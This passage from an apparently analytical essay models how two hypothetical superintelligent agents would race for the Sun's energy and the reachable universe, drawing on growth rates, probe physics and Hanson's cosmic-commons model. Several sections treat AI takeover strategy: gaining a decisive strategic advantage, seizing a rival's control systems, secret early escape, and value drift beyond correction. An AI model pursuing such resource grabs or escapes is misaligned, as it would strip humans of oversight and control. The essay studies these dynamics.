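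If A and B start colonies of the same size that double every month, and B starts one month after A, B's colony will always be half the size of A's. If B starts one year after A, A's colony will be 2¹², or 4,096, times as large. Both colonies grow until together they use the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the ratio between them then stays fixed if neither attacks.

A month's delay changes the final shares a great deal if colonies double every month, but very little if they double every year. The table gives A's final share for several cases, assuming equal starting sizes, equal and constant growth rates and no theft.

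| Time to double | B starts a week later | B starts a month later | B starts a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50.3% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| One month | 54.0% | 66.7% | 99.98% |
| One week | 66.7% | 95.3% | almost 100% |

Much therefore depends on how fast machines can copy themselves, and present industry is nowhere near these rates. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect rapid physical growth to begin after AI has rapidly improved itself, and to go more slowly than that self-improvement. They think AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. It would then run fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology would come last.

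Davidson has estimated that physical capital might double about once a year soon after AI reaches human level. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might impose. They also consider why the argument for feedback might be stronger for physical industry than for software. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objected that a self-replicating factory powered by solar panels might take significantly longer to double than Davidson and Hadshar allow, because of the energy needed to copy it.

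Another of Davidson's examples shows how a research lead would have to be combined with fast copying. A company has the only advanced AI and expects to keep its monopoly for nine more months. It owns $1 trillion of physical capital, and everyone else owns $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion when the monopoly ends and has overtaken the rest of the world. If its capital doubles once a year, it has only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson would at first have bet against monthly doubling immediately after human-level AI, but he later decided it was more plausible if the company's AI had already improved itself rapidly for a time.

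### Whether a rival would fall a year behind

A year's delay is disastrous for B in most of these cases, which is a good reason to doubt that B would wait that long. A commenter on Stone's essay compared such a wait to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The commenter argued that actors who can build a swarm with self-replicating machines can presumably use similar machines on Earth, and that everyone who has them will start growing as fast as possible.

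Stone replied that a rival might not wait but could still choose a different strategy, such as concentrating on its economy on Earth while a weaker actor invested heavily in space and overtook it. He thought a nation might succeed this way if it already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were too busy surviving to make long-term investments, or if it spent far more than they would consider reasonable.

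He also thought the project might stay hidden for a while, because collectors a millimetre thick could be nearly invisible from Earth and their owner could claim they only powered an asteroid mine. He gave this about a 20 percent chance of working, and then only for a short time. Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep such a project quiet, since closing the gap between today's space industry and a self-replicating factory would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

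Stone's reply seems stronger for human governments than for A and B. Governments neglect investments that pay off after decades, but a superintelligent B could do the doubling arithmetic as easily as A and would presumably watch the asteroids. If both had the technology at the same time, their delays would probably be short and their shares fairly equal. A larger gap would more likely arise because A developed the machines first, in which case A's research would have caused its lead in resources.

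Davidson raised a different objection in a comment on Stone's essay. He suspected that the economy could still grow by so many factors of ten on Earth that somebody would gain a decisive strategic advantage before the race for the Sun mattered. There is some support for this in the amount of energy still available on Earth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and nearly nine thousand times as much sunlight reaches Earth, which leaves room for about thirteen doublings. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, A went from 60 to 98 percent of all output in fewer than seven doublings of its own output. If growth on Earth were only exponential, A's share would not change, and both agents could still compete for the 31 further doublings between Earth's sunlight and the Sun's full output. Stone was open to the second stage not mattering very much. He also thought growth on Earth might slow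 or reach a limit, so that an actor who had started earlier in space would overtake the rest.

The case is weakest against a rival that is much more intelligent. Stone wrote that if he controlled a Dyson swarm with a human-level AI, Earth's economic power would not worry him, but a superintelligence on Earth would scare him. A smarter rival might take over the swarm's control systems or find a weapon its owner never considered. So A's larger holdings protect it only if B is not capable enough to take them, and nobody has worked out how much more capable than A it would need to be.

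## What the speed of light permits: reach, cost of speed and delay

However A and B divide the solar system, nearly all the matter either could ever own lies outside it. The speed of light limits how much territory an agent can aim for and how soon a distant settlement can help it at home.

### How much an agent could reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light leaving here today can never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe this puts out of reach.

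Astronomers measure such distances on an imaginary grid that stretches with space, so that each galaxy stays at roughly the same place on it. They set the grid so that its distances match ordinary distances today. If *a*(*t*) is the size of space at time *t* relative to its present size, something that keeps up a speed *v* relative to the galaxies around it covers a grid distance of

*R* = ∫ *v*/*a*(*t*) d*t*.

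Since *a*(*t*) keeps growing, each billion years of travel covers less of the grid than the one before. Ord expects lengths eventually to double every 12 billion years. If they did so from now on, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of the grid in the first 12 billion years, and the distance covered would halve in each 12 billion years after that, so light would never get past 17.3 billion light-years. The real limit is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion light-years, because space is currently expanding faster than one doubling every 12 billion years.

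The reachable universe is the sphere of that radius around us. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe. We can see the rest only because their light set out long ago, when they were much closer. A probe can reach some galaxies that are already receding faster than light, because the space it has crossed also expands. Its distance from home can therefore grow faster than light too, and it sometimes catches up.

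About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, or one part in five billion of the reachable total. Waiting 50 million years would shrink the reachable universe by about 1 percent, and waiting a billion years by about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

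The expansion of the universe therefore gives A very little reason to hurry, and A would have to do so only because of B. Ord calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it increases the probes' speed or the project's chance of success by even one part in five billion.

The radius that probes can reach is proportional to their speed, so the volume is proportional to the cube of their speed. Probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1*c*) reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as probes that travel close to the speed of light, and only if they maintain their speed. A coasting probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. According to *Space races*, a probe that starts at 0.5*c* and coasts reaches a distance of about 4 billion light-years. If it stops every billion years to gather resources and regain its speed, it reaches about 7.5 billion, which multiplies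 the volume within reach by more than six.

### What it would take to launch the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg designed their swarm to power the launch of a probe to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that the probe's self-copying part, including its AI and manipulator arms, weighs 30 grams. They took this figure partly from nature, where an acorn can weigh a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

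Fixed launchers in the solar system, such as magnetic guns, would bring the probe up to speed, so it would need to carry fuel only for stopping. This still makes it much heavier. A rocket that has to stop from speed *v* and finish with mass *m*₁ must begin with a mass of

*m*₀ = *m*₁ exp[artanh(*v*/*c*)/*u*],

where *u* is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at 0.084 for nuclear fusion. A 30-gram payload then needs a 13.6-tonne probe to stop from 0.8*c*, but a 1.3-billion-tonne probe to stop from 0.99*c*. An antimatter rocket, with *u* at 0.567, could do the latter with just over 3 kilograms. They rounded the masses up and compared four methods.

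| Method of stopping | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies | Probes per galaxy | Time to power the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

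The last method relies on cosmic expansion to slow the probe, so it would suit only very distant galaxies. The totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies.

The claim that six hours of sunlight would be enough comes from the fusion case, in which about 1.5 billion probes would need 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If the swarm is one-third efficient, as before, and the launchers waste half the power they receive, one-sixth of the sunlight would become kinetic energy. Over six hours, that would supply about the amount needed.

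With 500-tonne payloads, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg consider even this trivial on a cosmic scale, but it would matter in a race. If A could make 30-gram payloads and B only 500-tonne ones, A could finish launching before B had sent more than a tiny fraction of its fleet, even if both had equal power. Self-improvement that led to better designs could therefore be a large advantage.

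The calculation is also sensitive to dust. At 0.99*c*, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most that Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe can survive. To expect one survivor, an agent must launch

*N* = exp(*dσρ*)

probes, where *d* is the distance, *σ* is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For a front of one square centimetre and the longest journeys at 0.99*c*, they get about 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the same formula would give about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

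Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies. In an interview with MIRI, an AI research institute, Sandberg said that a fast spacecraft in the plane of the Milky Way would probably hit grains, at least in some directions. He and Armstrong suggest building launch sites a few kiloparsecs outside our galaxy (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). If A and B needed such sites, the race between galaxies could not begin for thousands of years, giving whichever was behind plenty of time to improve its probes.

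### What the last fraction of light speed costs

A probe of mass *m* has kinetic energy

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − β²)

and β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For one kilogram, *mc*² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 75 minutes of all the power humanity uses. The table gives the energy in these units, the time for a trip of a billion light-years with expansion ignored, and the share of the reachable universe that a probe could get to if it kept up its speed.

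| Speed | γ − 1 | Trip time (million years) | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 1,010.1 | 97.0% |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 1,001.0 | 99.7% |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 | 1,000.1 | 99.97% |

Going from 0.99*c* to 0.9999*c* takes more than eleven times the energy and shortens the trip by 1 percent. On a trip of about a billion years, that saves ten million years, which would decide who arrived first. The first part of the increase, from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*, also puts about 530 million more galaxies within reach.

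Having to stop further increases the energy needed for higher speeds. Even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would have to start braking with 14 times the payload's mass at 0.99*c*, 45 times at 0.999*c* and 141 times at 0.9999*c*. The launch energy would then be 86, 955 and about 9,900 times the payload's *mc*², so each extra nine would multiply it by ten or eleven. A probe that could brake against the magnetic field of its target galaxy would avoid much of this extra mass and energy.

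Above a certain speed, a probe can't survive the trip, so more energy doesn't help. *Space races* estimates that every cubic metre of interstellar space contains about 600,000 protons, which strike a fast probe like the beam of a particle accelerator. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*. A cylinder one metre long with a front of one square centimetre wouldn't reach that temperature until about 0.99995*c*.

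A heavier probe can survive hitting a larger grain, but even diamond can absorb only about 66 million joules per kilogram before all its bonds break. By this measure, to survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, a probe would need to weigh at least 21 kilograms at 0.99*c* and about 240 kilograms at 0.9999*c*.

These limits come from physics, so they would apply to both A and B. The physicist S. Jay Olson argues in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) that any ambitious civilisation would probably face a very similar practical speed limit. If A and B both reached technological maturity before launching, neither could expect its probes to be much faster than the other's, though one might still be able to launch more.

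### How large a head start a faster follower can make up

Suppose A launches first, at speed β*c*, towards a system *d* light-years away. Its probe takes *d*/β years. Nothing B sends can take less than *d* years, so B can never make up a delay longer than

*d*(1/β − 1) years,

however good its technology becomes.

| Destination | A at 0.99*c* | A at 0.999*c* | A at 0.9999*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 16 days | 1.6 days | 3.7 hours |
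| Far side of the galaxy (100,000 light-years) | 1,010 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| A billion light-years | 10.1 million years | 1.0 million years | 100,000 years |

If B starts *T* years later at a higher speed β₂*c*, it draws level after

*L* = *T*/(1/β − 1/β₂) light-years.

For example, a follower travelling at 0.999*c*, one year behind a leader at 0.99*c*, catches up after about 110 light-years. With the same lag, a follower at 0.99999*c* needs about 11,100 light-years to catch a leader at 0.9999*c*. Most of our galaxy and every other large galaxy would still be ahead of them at that point.

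So better technology could still change the shares a great deal. If B launched a month late, it would lose the nearest stars, but with slightly faster probes it would arrive first almost everywhere else. If A's probes were already travelling at the practical limit, B could not overtake them, and its delay at launch would remain the same at every destination. A could also send a second fleet from home using B's faster design, and draw level if it got the design soon enough.

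An agent aiming at distant galaxies should spend much longer on research before launching than one aiming at the nearest stars. According to *Space races*, waiting a year to launch at a target a billion light-years away is worthwhile if it raises the probe's speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. For the nearest star, the same wait would have to make a 0.5*c* probe about 13 percent faster. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait for technological maturity before launching at distant targets, although a weaker rival would have a reason to leave early in secret.

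An agent can also lose a head start by using it poorly. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group sends probes straight to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, and they take about 240 years. The second group can reach only 0.55*c* and would need about 360 years to get there directly. Instead, it settles nearby systems first, uses their resources to launch much faster probes and arrives after 214 years. If it gathered resources for less than 7 years or more than 40, it would lose. But the first group could have taken the nearby systems itself, so the example depends on that group making a mistake.

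Cosmic expansion could make a head start permanent, because the leader might settle galaxies that its rival could no longer reach. The head start would have to be very long. If A travelled at 0.99*c* and B at 0.999*c*, A would have to leave about 150 million years before B to put its outermost galaxies beyond B's reach.

### Rivals as growing spheres

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compares settlement to bubbles forming in a boiling liquid. Expanding civilisations appear at random places and times, and each grows as a sphere until it meets another. In his model, each strategy has its own rate of appearance, its own speed and a delay between the first probe's arrival and the visible use of the matter there. He uses the model to study competition between fast strategies and common ones, and the advantage of moving first.

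The standard formula for bubbles shows how this works. With a single strategy and no delay, the fraction of space still unclaimed at time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′)*V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′],

where *f* is the rate at which new spheres appear per unit of volume and *V* is the volume that a sphere starting at *t*′ would have by time *t*. While expansion can be ignored, *V* grows with the cube of both speed and age. A strategy that is twice as fast therefore claims as much as one that is eight times as common, until the spheres start to run into each other. A sphere twice as old as its neighbour is also eight times as large.

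The model assumes that every civilisation reaches the limits of technology before it expands, and that nobody retakes a region once someone has filled it. Resource capture alone therefore decides contests in the model.

When two spheres meet, the boundary between them is a curved surface called a hyperboloid. Olson works out its shape from the speed, the separation and the starting times in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016). When both sides travel at the same speed, a boundary can form only if the second starts before the first's probes reach it. Civilisations in distant galaxies would easily satisfy this condition, so a latecomer would keep the region around its home.

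A and B would not each get a region of their own, because they start almost in the same place. Suppose their bases are as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, about eight light-minutes. If A sends probes to every destination at nearly the speed of light, and B does the same ten minutes later, A's probes arrive first everywhere. In practice, neither could launch everything at once, since even a complete swarm would take hours to power all the launches, and a partial swarm would take much longer. The agent with more power could send more probes before its rival launched probes to the same destinations, which supports Stone's view that the contest for the Sun matters more than the one for the galaxy.

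Other civilisations might already hold some of what A and B want. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a preprint by the astronomer David Kipping, who models this using how often civilisations start sending self-replicating probes, how fast the probes spread and when the first ones appear. If the probes spread at 0.1*c* and first appear 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one origin per 240,000 galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. A slightly higher rate would fill nearly all of the universe.

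We see no sign of this. If that is because expanding civilisations are extremely rare, A and B may find the reachable universe almost entirely unclaimed. But if it is because others have tried and failed, as probes can't survive such journeys, then Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are far too optimistic and A and B may never get beyond our galaxy. Kipping's model leaves out the engineering, so we can't use it to decide between these explanations.

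### When distant resources become useful at home

A probe takes at least *d* years to reach a system *d* light-years away, and anything sent back takes at least another *d* years, so A's settlement there can't help A at home until at least 2*d* years after launch. For the nearest star, this is eight and a half years, even if the probe travels at the speed of light and can send energy back as soon as it arrives. If it must first spend forty years building a swarm, which is roughly how long *Space races* allows, the first useful energy reaches home after nearly fifty years.

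If A and B settle their contest within months, other stars cannot affect the result. In one month, an agent could use only what lies within fifteen light-days, about 2,600 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. All the planets are within that range, but real machines would take far longer than light to reach most of them. An early mission to another star would only weaken B at home, as in Stone's example of Alpha Centauri.

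B might still send one in order to survive. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group trying to escape a stronger one could scatter probes in many directions, and the stronger group would be unlikely to catch them all. They add that the best way to prevent an escape is to reach the destinations first. A might therefore send probes across most of the reachable universe to keep B out, even if it had no other use for those galaxies.

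### Whether an agent spread over light-years is still one agent

A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, about six and a half minutes to cross a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. These delays would seem like eleven minutes, 45 days and a billion years to a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, the speed in Yudkowsky's earlier example.

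On Earth, A could therefore act as one agent, much as a company does. Its swarm could follow a single building plan, since a delay of a few minutes hardly matters to a project that takes years. But if B attacked one side of the swarm, the news would take minutes to reach the other side, so each part would need authority to defend itself. Settlements around other stars would have to make nearly all their own decisions.

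They would still work towards A's goal if A had copied it into every probe and none of the copies changed. Ord mentions the risk that a civilisation's values drift over such long periods until it is effectively a different civilisation. If this happened to the probes, A's attempt to beat its rival would have created new ones. A could try to correct them by signal, but this becomes impossible beyond a certain distance.

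Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.5 billion light-years (he uses 16.6) as a budget. A journey at speed β*c* to a distance *R* uses up *R*/β of it, and each signal between the new settlement and home uses up another *R*. The greatest distance that allows *n* signals is therefore

*R*ₙ = β*R*ₘₐₓ/(1 + *n*β),

and the share of the settled volume within that distance is 1/(1 + *n*β)³. If A expands at about 0.26*c*, half of its final territory can never send a single signal home. Near the speed of light, seven-eighths of it can't. Only about one part in 27 could send a signal and receive a reply. Nearby galaxies would have many more chances. NGC 300, about six million light-years away, could exchange roughly 2,770 signals with the Milky Way, though each would take millions of years to arrive.

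Olson applies this to Bostrom's example of an agent that cares only about its home planet. Such an agent gains nothing from a settlement that can never signal home, so it should stop expanding at *R*₁. The same would apply to A if its goal required somebody at home to know the digits of pi. B's paperclips would count wherever it made them, so B would have a reason to continue into the outer seven-eighths. A would lose nothing by letting B do so, because settlements too far away to signal A's home could not send weapons there either.

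## The case that uncoordinated competition wastes most resources

Even if A and B never fought, each might spend most of what it captured on reaching the next system before the other. In his 1998 paper, Hanson argued that settlers would do this if they spread for long enough without coordinating. The outermost settlers would do it even if they noticed the waste and disliked it, because any who spent less on the race would fall behind. He called this burning the cosmic commons, since the settlers would use up unowned resources in the race to claim them and leave little for anything else.

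### What Hanson assumes

Hanson pictures space as nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed", possibly a self-replicating probe, lands at a star system, grows a colony and later launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces ownership of empty systems, so each goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thought ownership would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

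Settlers' strategies must also differ or change over the generations, each colony must be free to choose its own, and the process must last long enough for selection to work. If some colonies move outward even slightly faster than others, the outermost ones will eventually all descend from fast ancestors.

Finally, Hanson's model holds technology fixed, which rules out self-improvement. If A could still invent better seeds, its later ones might overtake its earlier ones, and whoever did the best research would take the frontier. Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, concludes that the first probe to arrive would probably be much more advanced than the earliest ones launched. Hanson's model therefore describes settlers at technological maturity, when A's and B's seeds are equally good.

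### Why only one seed from each colony succeeds

Let *R* be the resources a colony has when it launches, after paying for the launching equipment. If each seed costs *C*, the colony can launch *R*/*C* of them. Let *M* be the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip, on average (Hanson's own symbol for this is *A*). The average number that survive is then

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *M*),

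which Hanson calls generational growth. For example, a colony that can launch a million seeds, of which one in a thousand survives, has a *G* of 1,000.

At the edge of settlement, every system ahead is empty, so each surviving seed founds a new colony. A colony with a *G* of 1,000 could therefore launch earlier, with fewer seeds, or send them farther, with more losses, and still found more than one new colony. If some colonies did this, their descendants would multiply and overtake the original frontier. The same would happen at any *G* above 1, while below 1 the settlers would die out. The frontier is therefore stable only when *G* equals 1, so on average one seed from each colony succeeds and the rest fail.

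Hanson frames this as finding the fastest sustainable speed. Frontier settlers use whichever strategy maximizes *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more, where *x* is the distance between one generation and the next and *T* is the time from one landing to the next.

Suppose, as an invented example, that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that 90% of those still flying fail every ten light-years. A colony's growth speeds up for thirty years and then slows down. The table shows how far the colony can send seeds and still have one survive, and how fast the frontier then moves.

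| Years before launch | Seeds it can launch | Distance that one seed survives | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 light-years | 0.333*c* |
| 20 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 0.375*c* |
| 30 | 1 million | 60 light-years | 0.400*c* |
| 40 | 10 million | 70 light-years | 0.389*c* |
| 50 | 32 million | 75 light-years | 0.375*c* |

Colonies that launch after thirty years win the race. Each turns all its resources into a million seeds and gets one new colony in return.

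However, high losses alone do not make settlement wasteful. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also predicts that most probes will fail, and suggests launching 100 or 1,000 at every galaxy. Even trillions of launches would use only about 0.1 percent of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. A civilisation without rivals could stop there and use the rest for something else. But colonies at Hanson's frontier put all of *R* into seeds, because a colony that kept some of it could have moved faster by putting that into seeds too.

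### Why better seeds would not reduce the waste

Settlers in Hanson's model can spend more resources on "harder" seeds, which are less likely to fail on the way. In the case he calls constant mortality, a seed has the same chance of failing in every light-year. Doubling its hardness halves that chance, which reduces *M* for the whole journey to its square root.

If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, one in a million will survive when the seeds are twice as hard, and one in a thousand when they are twice as hard again. A trillion plain seeds are therefore worth a million of the harder ones or a thousand of the hardest. A colony would spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to double the hardness once, and up to a thousand times that amount to double it again.

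Hanson also derives a rule for smaller changes, but he seems to overstate it. He says the ideal ratio of a percentage rise in cost to a percentage rise in hardness is at least *M*. His equation gives the natural logarithm of *M*, which is about 28 when *M* is a trillion. Even so, making a seed 1 percent harder would justify spending about a third more on it.

Colonies would not keep more of their resources if hardening took less than this. *G* would then be above 1, and some colonies would use the savings to launch sooner or send their seeds farther until *G* fell back to 1. In the example, hardening that doubled the range without using any resources would let a colony send its million seeds 120 light-years instead of 60. The frontier would speed up from 0.400*c* to 0.444*c*. Its settlers would stop half as often, but they would still use up everything they had at each stop.

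### Growing first or grabbing first

Hanson finds that even when every system goes to whoever lands first, settlers at the frontier who face constant mortality wait to launch until growth at their own system has begun to slow.

The reason is that each tenfold increase in the number of seeds adds the same distance to their range. While the colony's growth is speeding up, its next year of growth will add more range than an average year so far, so it should stay. If *s* is the time since landing and *R*′ is the rate at which *R* is growing, the best moment to launch satisfies

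*R*′/*R* = ln(*R*/*C*)/*s*.

The left side is the current growth rate, and the right side is effectively the average rate since landing. In the table, the current rate is above the average until year 30 and below it afterwards.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion for what he calls a travelling wave, a pattern of settlement that keeps its shape as it moves outward. This version doesn't need constant mortality, but it assumes that systems become harder to claim as others fill them. Because economic growth on Earth has sped up over history, Hanson infers that settlers with frontier preferences would stay in our solar system until that trend reversed.

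Settlers in a travelling wave are also extremely patient. The value they place on a new colony depends on how close it is to the frontier, not on the date. They would therefore accept any delay, even a million years, for an investment whose returns kept up with the wave. But they would discount a gain that left their descendants farther behind the frontier. Hanson suggests that this might matter for research in a model where technology could still improve.

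For A and B, these results favour growing before grabbing other stars. Stone also recommends this order, for different reasons. But the results do not imply that A should leave nearby asteroids alone while it grows. Each system in Hanson's model has one owner, whereas A and B start in the same system, so B could take whatever A left unclaimed. Hanson says that the beginning of the process needs more work, especially on risk and changing technology.

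Constant mortality also can't hold exactly throughout the wave. If it did, two short flights would lose the same share of seeds as one long flight, so a seed in a crowded region would always do better to fly on and land where more systems were empty. Every seed would therefore keep flying, and none would ever land. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and concludes that his assumption that settlers are indifferent to risk fails in that case.

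### What the race leaves behind

Most colonies gradually fall behind the frontier through bad luck, and their seeds then arrive in regions where many systems are already occupied. If nine systems in ten are occupied and a seed can't tell which ones, it has a 10 percent chance of choosing an empty system. If an occupied system looks empty only a tenth as often as an empty one does, the chance rises to about 53 percent under Hanson's formula.

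Nearly half the seeds that survive the journey would still find their target system occupied. Settlers would therefore put more resources into telescopes and scouts, launch more seeds and accept poorer systems, which adds to the waste from the race.

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling, meaning whatever supports rapid growth, but leaves thick tree trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry would leave most of a star's light and much of its mass behind if collecting them took too long, as it might. He suggests this may be why we see so many unused stars, even if settlers passed this way long ago.

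The model therefore doesn't establish that settlers would burn most of the matter and energy they reached. The share they burned would depend on how much they could use quickly. Suppose they took apart a system's planets, used all the star's light for a century and then moved on. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so they would have used only about one part in a hundred million of its lifetime light. But if they could turn most of the star's mass into launch energy within that century, they might leave almost nothing.

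Any resources the first settlers left behind would also go to waste if nobody collected them later. Slower settlers might collect them, and Hanson calls his neglect of later waves perhaps the most serious gap in his 1998 paper. A second wave travelling at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half as much space at any given time, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

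In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds settlers who stay behind. A colony could leave them a small part of its capital when it launched its seeds, and competition at the frontier would select against this only weakly. These settlers could rebuild, claim the abandoned systems nearby and fill the region again. The permanent loss would then be the resources the seeds had used up. Hanson assumes that settlers cannot quickly reuse those resources, so the size of the loss is partly an assumption of the model.

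### Why coordination would have to come early

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson also thinks the crucial era for coordinating to prevent the race begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating rapidly, anyone who leaves without permission risks being overrun by a richer, more advanced fleet that sets out later. This threat weakens as growth and innovation at home slow. With equal technology and a limit on speed, pursuers cannot catch settlers who keep moving away, and weapons fired from far away are easier to dodge.

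Together, the two works suggest that frontier settlers prefer to leave when growth at home begins to slow, which is also when those at home begin to lose the power to stop them. If A and B waited until then to agree on limits, some of their probes might already be out of reach.

Hanson's extreme case of successful coordination is a strong central government that lasts a million years and keeps all the colonists' personalities nearly the same. Each colonist would work to prevent deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and its future self. If they all wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow. He also describes groups of colonies along a single path that cooperate to avoid sending seeds to the same system. This would reduce duplicated landings, but the groups would still race each other.

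A and B alone provide only two strategies for selection to work on, but Hanson thinks one or two settlers determined to win at any cost might be enough, given many generations. A superintelligent agent could also work out the fastest strategy before launching anything, without waiting for selection to find it.

A would still need a reason to use that strategy. It wants to calculate digits of pi, and being at the frontier helps only if it leads to more computation. If A could calculate more digits by keeping half of each system, it might knowingly let B take the frontier. Hanson accepts that some settlers may think winning requires too much sacrifice, but he expects fewer of them farther out.

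He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now, but he doesn't claim that this future is likely.

### Settlers that spoil what they pass

Competition could also waste resources without generations of selection. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are inactive for most of their journey. A different probe could collect matter and copy itself in flight, with the copies spreading out so that a fleet reached the target galaxy together.

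Suppose A's ordinary probe lands at the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. B's fleet, which left 10,000 years later at the same speed, approaches the galaxy face-on. When B arrives, A's probes have spread at most 10,000 light-years from the centre and cover at most 4 percent of the disc. B reaches nearly all of the rest first. Unless its technology was already mature, B could also have improved its engines on the way, since a journey of a billion light-years at 0.99*c* would take about 140 million years by the fleet's own clocks.

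However, the matter along the route is nearly at rest compared with the fleet. To use a tonne of it on board, B must accelerate it to the fleet's speed and throw something else backwards with equal momentum. Even a perfect rocket needs as much fuel to speed up as to stop, so B would have to start with about 14 tonnes for every tonne it brought aboard at 0.99*c*, and far more at higher speeds.

The rest would stream away behind the fleet and be much harder for anyone who followed to use. The faster the leaders travelled, the more they would spoil, and each would have a reason to go faster because the first to arrive gets the best resources. If they all did, a large part of the reachable universe could end up as exhaust.

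Stopping to collect matter also takes time and energy. Going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* increases speed by only 0.9 percent, and a route that zigzags about 8 degrees to either side of a straight line cancels that gain. A fleet could avoid these losses by stopping rarely, so the fastest fleets might compete to make the fewest stops, but they would then spoil less of what they pass. The argument identifies a clear motive for waste but doesn't show how much settlers would burn, or whether others could recover some of the energy in the exhaust.

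### How much selection the waste needs

Selection at Hanson's frontier is also quite weak in each generation. In the earlier example, suppose a colony spends half its resources on its own goal and launches 500,000 seeds instead of a million. The seeds' range falls only from 60 to 57 light-years, because range depends on the logarithm of the number of seeds. The next table shows how fast such settlers would advance and how late they would arrive compared with settlers who kept nothing.

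| Share kept for other uses | Speed | Delay after 60 light-years | Delay after 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.396*c* | 1.6 years | 2,600 years |
| Nine-tenths | 0.385*c* | 6 years | 10,000 years |

After one generation, a small accident at launch could matter more than being thrifty. But in a race across the galaxy, which lasts well over a thousand generations, the thrifty settlers would lose by thousands of years. So the claim that competition drives out every other use of resources depends heavily on the number of generations, which is limited because the reachable universe is finite.

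The case also depends on how far a seed can travel. In 2008, Hanson assumed that long trips between stars are neither too hard nor too easy, and in particular that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a seed that could do almost exactly that. *Space races* points out that their plan involves few generations, which leaves little opportunity for selection.

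Travel could also be too hard. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* questions whether engines could be as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. The fuel needed to stop a probe depends so strongly on engine efficiency that this efficiency may determine whether settlers can expand at all. If seeds required so many resources that no strategy brought *G* up to 1, Hanson's frontier would die out.

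Even without many generations, A and B could still waste a great deal if both had reached the highest speed a probe can survive. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* notes that extra probes would then act like lottery tickets, since each gives its owner another chance of arriving first or of surviving when the rival's probe fails. Launching more of them could use up any amount of resources. The paper also cites an estimate that using resources early instead of saving them for the far future could lose a factor of 10³⁰. That loss would matter to A if waiting let it calculate more digits from the same energy, but waiting would not give B any more metal for its paperclips.

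## The case that competition would waste little

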